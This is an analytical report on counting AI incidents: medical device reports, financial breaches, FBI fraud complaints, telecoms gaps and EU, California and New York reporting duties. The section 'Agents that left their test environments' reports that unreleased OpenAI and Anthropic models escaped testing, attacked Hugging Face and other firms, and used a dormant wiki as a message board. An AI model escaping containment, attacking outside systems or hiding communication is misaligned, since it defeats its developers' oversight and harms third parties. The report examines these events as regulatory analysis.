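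Suppose doctors used device A 100,000 times and device B 1,000 times, and A has 50 reports while B has 10. A has one report for every 2,000 uses and B has one for every 100, so B has fewer reports but 20 times the reporting rate. The number of reports can also differ from the number of events, because one report can summarise many events and several organisations can report the same event.

The FDA planned to replace MAUDE in May 2026 with the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which it had introduced that March for drugs, vaccines and cosmetics. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, explains that the new system leaves the duty to report unchanged. If the system works for devices as it does for drugs, users will be able to produce charts automatically and search reports back to 1986, whereas MAUDE covers ten years. Morgan Lewis expects more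 people to misread the data as a result. That seems likely, because the new system will chart comparisons between two products in seconds, and the FDA warns against such comparisons.

### Reports about AI-enabled devices

MAUDE has fields for a device's brand name, its type and the patient's weight, but none for whether the device uses AI. Researchers therefore start with a list of AI-enabled products and search for reports about them. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) did this for devices that the FDA had cleared since 2010. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation available in full from Tuoi Tre News, covered more recent reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared reports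 with product recalls.

| Study | AI-enabled devices | Period of reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | 2010 to 2023 | 943 reports |
| Reuters, in Tuoi Tre News | 1,357 | 2021 to October 2025 | At least 1,401 reports, of which at least 115 mention software, algorithms or programming |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | Up to August 2024 | 52 devices with a matching report |

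The studies used different lists of devices and covered different periods, so the difference between 943 and 1,401 is not a growth rate. Both totals are also very small compared with the two million reports the FDA receives each year. Reuters' 1,401 reports are roughly one in 7,000 of all reports filed over the same period.

A report about an AI-enabled device may have nothing to do with its AI. Only 115 of the reports that Reuters found, about 8%, mention software. The number of AI failures could be lower than 115, since some of those reports may concern ordinary software bugs. It could also be higher, because a surgeon who reports a misplaced instrument may not know that an algorithm gave the wrong position.

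### Two products with most of the reports

In Babic and colleagues' data, two products account for 63% of the 943 reports. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes in patients' samples accounts for 319, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor accounts for 275.

The study also states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. This is hard to reconcile with its table, in which the four most common product codes (the FDA's labels for device types) cover 776 reports, or 82%. Reports are highly concentrated by either figure, but they are more concentrated for AI-enabled devices than for others only if the 98% figure is correct.

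The number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous a product is. Many of the glucose monitor reports describe mistakes by users, such as a man who used expired test strips. The only two deaths in the dataset both involved users of this monitor, but according to the reports, the device was not to blame for either. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two companies may be more diligent about reporting. A remote heart monitoring system had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

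All 943 reports also omit the event's location, and 32% omit its date, compared with about 22% of reports on medical devices in general. Without a date, an analyst can only assign the event to the year it was reported, which is also a problem with many AIM entries.

The main example in the Reuters investigation shows how much the interpretation of incident counts depends on exposure. In 2021 a Johnson & Johnson company added machine learning to TruDi, a system that shows surgeons the position of their instruments during sinus operations. In about three years before that, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and other adverse events, with at least ten people injured by November 2025. The average number of reported events rose from fewer than three a year to about 25.

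Reuters doesn't report how many operations used TruDi, so wider use could explain some or all of this ninefold rise. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. TruDi's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that no credible evidence linked the system or its AI to the injuries. The rise is a good reason to investigate TruDi, but it doesn't show whether the AI contributed to the injuries.

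Even the number of failures in a small group of reports can be uncertain. According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It blamed some of the other reports on how data appeared on screen, and declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

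Recalls partly show how many problems the reports miss. In the study by Ren and colleagues, companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices by the end of August 2024. Only 14 of the 43 had a matching report in MAUDE. Even after the researchers added safety notices from 18 European countries, 22 of the recalled devices had no match in either source.

The search may have missed some reports because it relied on the names of devices and manufacturers. A company may also recall a product before it harms anyone, so even a complete record of harm would not cover every recall. Still, a device with no reports is not necessarily safe. Having a report is more informative, since companies had recalled 27% of the devices with a MAUDE report but only about 3% of the rest.

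### Why a missed diagnosis rarely becomes a device report

Radiology products make up 692 of the 903 devices in the study by Ren and colleagues, but of the two products with the most reports in the data from Babic and colleagues, one identifies microbes and the other measures blood sugar. Radiology software may be safer, but its mistakes are also harder to notice. A missed tumour may go undetected for a year, whereas someone who doubts a glucose reading can repeat the test within minutes.

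When doctors do discover the mistake, they still have to decide whether the device malfunctioned. Babic and colleagues describe software that estimates an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. The estimate may still be correct, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the software gave 100 patients an 80% chance each and only 30 had the disease, it would clearly be unreliable. This fault shows up only across the group, but the FDA's system collects reports about individual events.

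The same is true of software that gets gradually worse. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 people with cancer each year, and its software detects 90% of the cancers, as the manufacturer promised, and misses 100. If the hospital's patients change and the detection rate falls to 85%, the software misses 150, but nothing distinguishes the 50 extra cases from the expected 100. A doctor investigating any one of them could reasonably conclude that the product was working as described.

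Doctors may also stop relying on a poor tool without telling anyone. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical product for sorting emergency patients that is so unhelpful staff ignore it. Nobody has a reason to file a report, although the hospital has paid for software that doesn't work and other hospitals may be about to buy it.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in a product's training data, places of use and performance. These updates would be a better way to detect a falling detection rate than reports of individual mistakes. Hospitals would have to tell manufacturers which patients turned out to be ill, since a manufacturer can't otherwise know how many cases its software missed.

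A thorough investigation can turn a missed diagnosis into a useful report. A coding guide from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) includes a worked example in which software fails to flag pneumonia in a 73-year-old patient with chronic lung disease, who then needs intensive care. Investigators find that the training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses, and that the problem appeared only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve detection of other conditions.

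The guide has a code for a false negative result, and two others for when an investigation finds a problem in the AI's training or validation and traces the failure to it. These two are the closest thing to an AI marker in device reporting, but they apply only after an investigation has found such a problem, so a failure that nobody investigates would get neither. The FDA's list of public MAUDE fields includes codes for the device problem and the effect on the patient, but not for investigation findings.

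Much medical use of AI happens outside this system. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey that found 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information, twice the share in 2024. Only 15% of these users had tried a product from a health-care provider, while about 72% had used ChatGPT. If a general-purpose chatbot gives someone dangerous advice at home, the case will probably not appear in MAUDE, because the developer does not sell the chatbot as a medical device.

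### Data breaches at large financial firms

Financial firms have strong reasons to investigate data breaches, because the law often requires them to disclose what they find. In the US, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission tightened its rules on protecting customer information in May 2024. These records should be better than news reports. Mengesha and colleagues tried to use breach data to find out whether AI-assisted attacks on large firms were becoming more successful.

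The researchers asked how many financial firms with at least 1,000 employees had suffered a data breach in an attack that used AI. AIM had three matching entries for the year to October 2024 and four for the following year, and the AIID had even fewer. So they turned to the annual breach reports of the US telecoms company Verizon, which combine anonymised cases from police forces, insurers, forensic firms and Verizon's own investigators.

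| Confirmed breaches in finance and insurance | November 2023 to October 2024 | November 2024 to October 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with at least 1,000 employees | 117 | 50 | −57% |
| Smaller firms (by subtraction) | 162 | 358 | +121% |
| Firms of unknown size | 648 | 892 | +38% |
| **All firms** | **927** | **1,300** | **+40%** |

Breaches rose by 40% across the sector but fell by more than half at firms known to be large. Firms of unknown size account for about 70% of the breaches in both years, so these figures are not enough to conclude that big banks improved their defences while attackers moved on to smaller targets. If just over 27% of the breaches at firms of unknown size were at large firms in each year, the total for large firms did not change, and if the share was any higher, the total rose.

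The organisations that contribute cases to Verizon also change from year to year. If one forensic firm with several big banks as clients stopped contributing, Verizon's count of breaches at large firms could fall without any change in the attacks.

Large firms probably resolve many attacks without outside help, too. Of the incidents at large firms, 87% in the first year and 96% in the second were confirmed breaches, compared with 28% and 34% for the sector as a whole. Mengesha and colleagues doubt that nearly every attack on a large bank succeeds. They think banks handle most failed attacks internally, so mainly the successful ones reach Verizon's contributors.

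None of the available sources records how many financial breaches involved AI. Mengesha and colleagues instead assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector now use AI in some way, even if only to write a more convincing email. Verizon's 2026 report partly supports this assumption. It includes data from Anthropic on 793 people or groups who had broken the company's rules, and the typical one had sought AI help with about 15 different attack techniques. But the data cover only attackers who used Anthropic's AI, so they can't show how many attackers use none.

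The assumption also makes the answer less useful. If every serious attack counts as AI-enabled, the number of AI-enabled breaches is the same as the number of breaches and can't show what difference AI made. A bank deciding how much to spend on detecting AI-written emails needs to know how many breaches began with one, and whether an ordinary email would have worked as well.

Exposure is equally hard to measure. The best denominator would be the number of attempted attacks, including undetected ones. The researchers could estimate only the number of possible targets, at between 1,500 and 2,500 large financial firms worldwide, which doesn't show how often each firm is attacked. The researchers rightly concluded from this evidence that the trend was unclassifiable.

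Financial firms send incident and breach reports directly to government supervisors, and Mengesha and colleagues suggest that these authorities may already have enough data to classify the trend. These reports would not have Verizon's problem of changing contributors. But they would show AI's role only if the firm had established how the attackers worked and the supervisor had asked about it.

### Fraud complaints that mention AI

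Records of fraud against individuals have a better marker of AI use. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects complaints from the public, and its report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI use. Mengesha and colleagues used the center's figures to study deepfake investment scams.

| Investment fraud complaints to the FBI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints | about 48,000 | about 73,000 |
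| Reported losses | $6.57 billion | $8.65 billion |
| Complaints that mention AI | no figure | about 4,400 |
| Losses in complaints that mention AI | no figure | $632 million |

Complaints rose by about half and losses by about a third, so the average loss per complaint fell from roughly $137,000 to $118,000. About 6% of the complaints in 2025 mentioned AI. With only one year of data, nobody can yet say whether that share is growing.

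The true share is probably higher, because a victim of a good deepfake may never realise that it was fake, although some victims may blame AI for a scam that did not use any. A future increase in the reported share could mean that scammers were using AI more, or that victims had become better at recognising it.

The complaints still show roughly how little the news-based databases contain. For 2025, the AIID had 21 matching entries on deepfake investment scams, compared with about 4,400 complaints that mentioned AI, or about one entry for every 210 complaints. However, a single entry can cover many victims, and the complaints are not limited to deepfakes. Most victims do not complain either. Mengesha and colleagues cite research in which only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud reported it to a government body or a consumer organisation, but that figure comes from surveys dated 2005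 to 2017.

To turn the complaints into a rate, researchers would need to know how many fraudulent approaches people receive, including those they ignore. Mengesha and colleagues think the number of approaches has probably grown faster than the number of victims, but they called this trend unclassifiable too.

### Telecoms, energy and aviation

Telephone networks use AI to direct traffic, predict equipment faults and block spam. In India, which has more than a billion telecoms subscribers, companies must report security incidents to the government within six hours. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined whether this duty and related laws would also cover AI failures. Agarwal works for India's Department of Telecommunications.

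They found that the duty to report an incident depends on whether it affects security. Under the telecoms rules of 2024, an incident is reportable if it poses a real or potential risk to "telecom cyber security". The country's general cyber rules are somewhat broader and would probably cover an AI error that shut down a whole network. The data protection law applies only if the failure compromises personal data.

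Many AI failures would fit none of these descriptions. An AI system might restart network equipment at the busiest time of day, send repair crews to the wrong places first after a storm, or give one region slower service for months because its demand forecast was wrong. Each failure would hurt customers, but without an attack or a data leak, the company might not have to report it.

This is a convincing account of a gap in the law, but it does not show how often such failures happen. Agarwal and Nene list plausible failures rather than documented ones, and they note that telecoms companies are reluctant to disclose real cases. Their proposed definition of a telecoms AI incident might also be too broad for a useful count, because it includes the introduction of "unpredictable outcomes in automated processes" even where nobody loses service. One company might report every odd decision by its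 software and another almost none, and the difference would depend more on how their lawyers read the definition than on how their networks performed.

Public incident databases can't fill the gap. Agarwal and Nene found that the AIID and AIAAIC mostly cover consumer products and social harms, and include few technical failures in critical infrastructure.

Electricity companies have similar reasons to keep technical failures private, and their failures can be just as hard to attribute. If a power company uses AI to choose which transformers to inspect, and the software misses one that later catches fire, the company might accurately report a power cut due to equipment failure without mentioning the software. An AI checkbox on the outage form would help only if the company also checked whether its old inspection schedule would have caught the fault. Outage rules differ between countries, and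 some may already include such a question. The closest thing to a public count is AIM's energy label, which covers more than power grids.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and count failures that did not involve AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Agarwal and Nene mention it as an example of how far a software failure can spread. The failure did not involve AI, but a researcher who treated every large software failure as a possible AI incident would count it.

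Aviation has much better data on exposure, since airlines and regulators know how many flights take place. But the number of flights is the right denominator only for the risk of flying. To find the harm rate of an AI tool that helps controllers space out landings, a researcher would need the number of landings for which controllers used the tool. A search for AI in the voluntary reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System would mainly find cases in which the reporter knew AI was involved and thought it worth mentioning.

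### How the sectors compare

The records differ most in whether they show that AI was involved. Researchers can count driverless car crashes because the reporting order applies to automated vehicles, and they can use the FDA's list of AI-enabled products to count reports on AI medical devices. For bank breaches and power cuts, they would have to establish AI's role case by case. Measuring exposure, or how much the AI is used, is a problem in every sector, though less so for driverless cars.

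| Record | Duty to report | AI marker | Exposure data | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport: US driverless car crashes | Yes, for the companies named in NHTSA's order | Yes | Not in the record, but Waymo publishes its mileage | Individual reports |
| Health care: US medical device reports | Yes, but hospitals need not report malfunctions | No, but researchers can match products to a list | No | Individual reports, partly redacted |
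| Finance: breaches in Verizon's reports | Firms have duties to authorities, not to Verizon | No | No | Yearly totals |
| Finance: fraud complaints to the FBI | No, victims choose whether to complain | Yes, for 2025, if the complaint mentions AI | No | Yearly totals |
| Telecoms: Indian security incidents | Yes, within six hours, but only for security risks | No mention of AI in the telecoms law | Subscriber numbers, but not AI use | Reports go to the government |
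| Energy: power cuts | Depends on the country | Unclear | Electricity supplied, but not AI use | Depends on the country |
| Aviation: US voluntary safety reports | No | Unclear, since reporters use their own words | Number of flights, but not AI use | Individual reports, without names |

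## Whether mandatory AI incident reporting would give a usable count

Most records kept by sector regulators don't show whether AI contributed to a failure. Laws that require companies to report AI incidents would solve that problem, because a company would file a report only if it suspected that an AI system had played a part. The count would also depend less on news coverage. Whether it could show a trend depends on which systems each law covers, how severe the harm must be before a company has to report it, and what the authorities publish.

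### Four reporting duties

The EU's AI Act requires incident reporting for high-risk systems (Article 73) and for the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk" (Article 55). California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to companies that develop such models. The entries for the two state laws reflect what the governors signed or announced in 2025.

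| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Threshold | "Serious incident" | "Serious incident" | Catastrophic harm, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some security breaches and deceptive behaviour by models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |
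| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National authority where the incident happened, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
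| Start | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 or later in practice | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Publication | Not required | Not required | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Individual reports need not be public |

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

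The list of laws may be incomplete. Mengesha and colleagues write that no other jurisdiction required AI-specific reports as of May 2026, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists both China and the EU as having a mandate for general-purpose AI in July 2025.

None of the authorities appears to have published a total by early December 2026. California will probably be first, because SB 53 requires its Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised summary each year from January 2027. The numbers are likely to be tiny, since the law covers only a handful of companies and mostly very severe events. If reportable incidents averaged a steady two a year, about one year in seven would have four or more by chance. Journalists could then report that incidents had doubled, even though the underlying rate had not changed.

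### Why Article 73 will start slowly

Article 73 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, whose amendments postponed the rules for classifying and controlling high-risk systems. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

The amendments do not postpone Article 73 itself. Providers of high-risk systems are formally already required to report serious incidents, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply, so few companies will probably report before December 2027. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) also describes the high-risk part of the regime as not yet live.

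The law will still not cover many existing systems after that date. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a company can keep selling a system without new obligations if it was lawfully on the market before the rules started and its design doesn't change significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 might therefore never be subject to the reporting duty that would apply to a nearly identical tool launched two months later. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

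Reports will therefore rise as companies replace old products, even if AI causes the same amount of harm. Leaving duplicates aside, the number of reports is:

**reports = serious incidents × share involving covered systems × share of those that companies report**

The table gives an invented example in which harm does not change.

| Year | Serious incidents | Involving covered systems | Reported by companies | Reports |
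|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1,000 | 20% | 30% | 60 |
| 2029 | 1,000 | 40% | 50% | 200 |
| 2030 | 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 360 |

Reports rise sixfold in two years. An analyst could remove part of this increase by comparing only systems that the law covered in both years, but reports would still double because the reporting rate doubled.

### Gaps in the high-risk industries

Article 73 leaves out some failures that people would expect a law on high-risk AI to cover. The biggest gaps are in transport and health care.

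| Industry | What Article 73 covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | AI safety components in road traffic management | Most failures of AI built into cars, trains and aircraft, which have their own EU rules |
| Health care | Breaches of fundamental rights by AI medical devices | Deaths and injuries involving those devices, which go through the medical device system |
| Finance | Credit scoring, and pricing of life and health insurance | Most other uses, such as trading and fraud detection |
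| Energy | AI safety components in electricity, gas and heating supply | Tools with no safety role, such as price forecasting |

The duty may be even narrower in finance and energy. If a provider already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A bank might then have to report a discriminatory loan refusal under the AI Act, but not a software failure that cost customers their savings.

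These exceptions save companies from reporting the same event twice. But a death caused by scan-reading software would then be in the medical device records, where an analyst would again have to work out whether AI was involved.

The threshold is also hard to apply consistently. If AI software causes a power cut and engineers restore supply two hours later, the event is an incident under the OECD definition because it disrupts critical infrastructure, but the disruption does not seem "irreversible". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises a similar question about how different assessors could apply the threshold uniformly. If one national authority treats every large power cut as serious and another treats almost none that way, their totals will mainly reflect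 that difference.

The Act required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and appears not to have issued a final version. The draft covers only Article 73, so it does not settle how developers of general-purpose models should read the same definition (European Commission, 2025).

### What a legal duty would add

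Despite these gaps, mandatory reports would have advantages over news articles. If a company has a known duty to report deaths and files nothing, that is at least some evidence that it knows of none. A lack of news articles is much weaker evidence, because journalists have no duty to find out whether anyone died.

Mandatory reports can also contain better evidence about causes. After reporting a serious incident, a provider must investigate it and assess the risk. The provider must not, until it has informed the authorities, alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The 2026 amendments let the AI Office order companies under its supervision to keep data and give the Office access to their systems.

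Mandatory reporting would help supply the logs and system records whose absence Ezell and colleagues identify as the main weakness of public databases. But they point out that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked for "root cause analysis" without explaining how to do one. Two companies could therefore send equally long reports, one tracing the fault to its training data and the other only describing what the system did.

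Inspections could show how many incidents companies fail to report. Suppose inspectors examine the logs of a random sample of companies and find 50 serious incidents, of which the companies had reported 40. The reporting rate is 80%, so 400 reports from the whole industry would imply about 500 incidents. The estimate would miss any harm that left no trace in the logs, but no comparable check is possible with news stories.

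Article 73 of the AI Act requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident. The amendments send reports about some systems to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Commission should therefore be able to produce a total, though Article 73 does not require it to release one. Mengesha and colleagues object that reports under the Act go to different parts of the EU system, with no mandate to consolidate or publish them. Their point about consolidation seems too strong for reports under Article 73.

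Mandatory reporting would give a usable count only if duplicate reports were merged first. A fault that harms people in five countries could produce five reports, one to each national authority. Companies may also send an incomplete report to meet the deadline and a full one later. Using the same identification number on all reports of an incident would solve most of this duplication, if companies did so more consistently than they do under NHTSA's crash-reporting order.

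### Agents that left their test environments

The first major dispute over the scope of the EU rules concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later disclosed similar incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies and that it was unclear whether the AI Act covered models that escape from testing.

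The uncertainty comes from an exemption for research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports disagreement about a test that was meant to be contained but affected real systems. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market and it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

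Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If they are right, two identical break-ins could be treated differently because only one involved a model already on sale. A company that did more of its risky testing before release could then report fewer incidents without causing less harm.

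Counting is harder still because there is no agreed unit. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the Commission's requests for information concern two incidents, one for each company. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) counts four victims: Hugging Face and three other firms. Anthropic has described four incidents of its own, so adding OpenAI's gives five. A yearly total could defensibly count this episode as two, four or five incidents.

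The Commission does not seem to have had a reliable figure either. Bot Mutiny writes that the AI Office sent its requests after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In November, more than a year after the reporting duty in Article 55 began, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. These questions suggest that the duty had not yet given the Commission a complete count even for two of the most closely watched companies, though it may have been checking figures it already had. By 6 December it was assessing their replies, and formal investigations could begin that month.

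Companies may also report more than the law requires. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about agents that used a dormant German wiki as a message board. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and serious damage to property seems unlikely. The Commission did not say which article the report came under or when it received the report.

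The code of practice encourages this kind of caution by stating that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This improves safety because regulators hear about problems earlier, but it makes companies harder to compare. If OpenAI reports borderline events and a competitor does not, OpenAI will have the higher total even if its models are equally safe.

Under California's SB 53, loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone, so a break-in that physically harmed nobody would not qualify on that ground. The same event could appear in the EU's records but not in California's, even though the two laws cover largely the same companies and models.

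### A common form for reports

The OECD published its common reporting framework in February 2025 to make records from different countries easier to compare. Of its 29 criteria, the most useful for counting are the date of the incident, the industry, and the type and severity of the harm. Recording the date would keep an old event from being mistaken for a new one. Someone who knows the case would record the industry, instead of a language model assigning it from a news summary.

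A severity field is especially valuable because it would let analysts compare countries with different reporting thresholds. Suppose country A requires a report for any injury and receives 500, while country B requires one only for deaths and serious injuries and receives 40. If 35 of country A's reports involve deaths or serious injuries, the comparable figures are 35 and 40. Without the severity field, country A would appear to have more than 12 times as many incidents as country B.

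But the OECD framework lets countries adapt their response to their own laws, so it does not create a common duty to report. Country B's minor injuries would still be missing from the count. Two countries could also use the same form but disagree about what "severe" means.

The clearest sign of official uptake is in the EU. The European Commission says it is seeking to align its approach to Article 73 with both the framework and AIM, and it promises in its draft guidance to follow the OECD "wherever possible". There appears to be no public list of countries that have adopted the framework. The framework is well designed, but it will not produce a dataset until several countries adopt it and publish the results.

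### Why reports can rise when harm does not

Drug regulators have long experience of reporting surges. In 2007, the manufacturer of Eltroxin, a thyroid tablet, changed its inactive ingredients in New Zealand but kept the active ingredient the same. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie reported in the *BMJ* in 2009 that New Zealand's monitoring centre had received 14 reports of adverse reactions to the tablet in the 30 years before the change and more than 1,400 in the 18 months after it.

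Reports rose roughly 2,000-fold, from about one every two years to more than 900 a year. Some patients may have reacted to the new tablets or needed a different dose, but it is very unlikely that the tablets had become 2,000 times more harmful. Television and newspapers had covered the complaints heavily, and a later study by the same research group found that reports increased after television coverage, including reports of the symptoms mentioned in it.

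The same could happen with AI if, for example, a widely covered lawsuit about a medical chatbot led doctors to start asking patients whether they had used one.

A new legal duty to report has a similar effect, though it should last longer. Companies have to learn that the duty exists, train staff and decide which events qualify. Counts from the first few years of mandatory reporting are therefore a poor baseline, and a fall after an initial surge could mean only that companies had finished reporting old cases.

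In hospitals, more incident reports can be a good sign. In 2009 Hutchinson and colleagues found that English acute hospitals with higher reporting rates tended to score better on safety culture in staff surveys. They found no link between reporting rates and death rates. Nurses have more reason to report a problem when they expect managers to fix it than when they expect blame. Aviation incident reports to NASA likewise multiplied while flying became much safer.

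Reports can also rise because a hospital is having more accidents. One way to tell whether accidents or only reporting has increased is to look at severity. If a hospital's reports rise from 100 to 200 while those involving serious harm fall from 10 to 8, staff are probably reporting more and patients are probably not being hurt more often. If serious cases also rise, from 10 to 20, the increase is more worrying.

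Records of minor failures would help show whether a rise in serious incidents came from more harm or better detection. The AI laws would make this difficult to check because they mostly require reports of severe harm. Hennis notes that under the EU code of practice, developers should consider near misses when they reassess risks, but that the AI Act never mentions near misses. Companies may therefore keep records of minor failures that regulators never receive.

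### Missing exposure data

The reports would still lack exposure data, because Article 73 does not require companies to report how often people use their systems. Adding a question about usage to the form would produce figures only for systems that had already had an incident.

Article 72 of the AI Act offers a better opportunity to collect data on use. It requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for their monitoring plans. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither Article 72 nor the corresponding part of the code of practice specifies how to analyse the monitoring data. The template could ask each provider for a yearly measure of use, such as the number of loan applications scored or job candidates screened.

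Companies might object that usage figures are commercially sensitive, but authorities could publish totals for each type of system instead of each product. The figures would not have to be exact to be useful. Suppose credit-scoring systems had 10 serious incidents in 2 million decisions one year and 15 in about 6 million the next. The rate would have fallen from 5 per million to 2.5. It would still have fallen if the second usage figure were a third too high.
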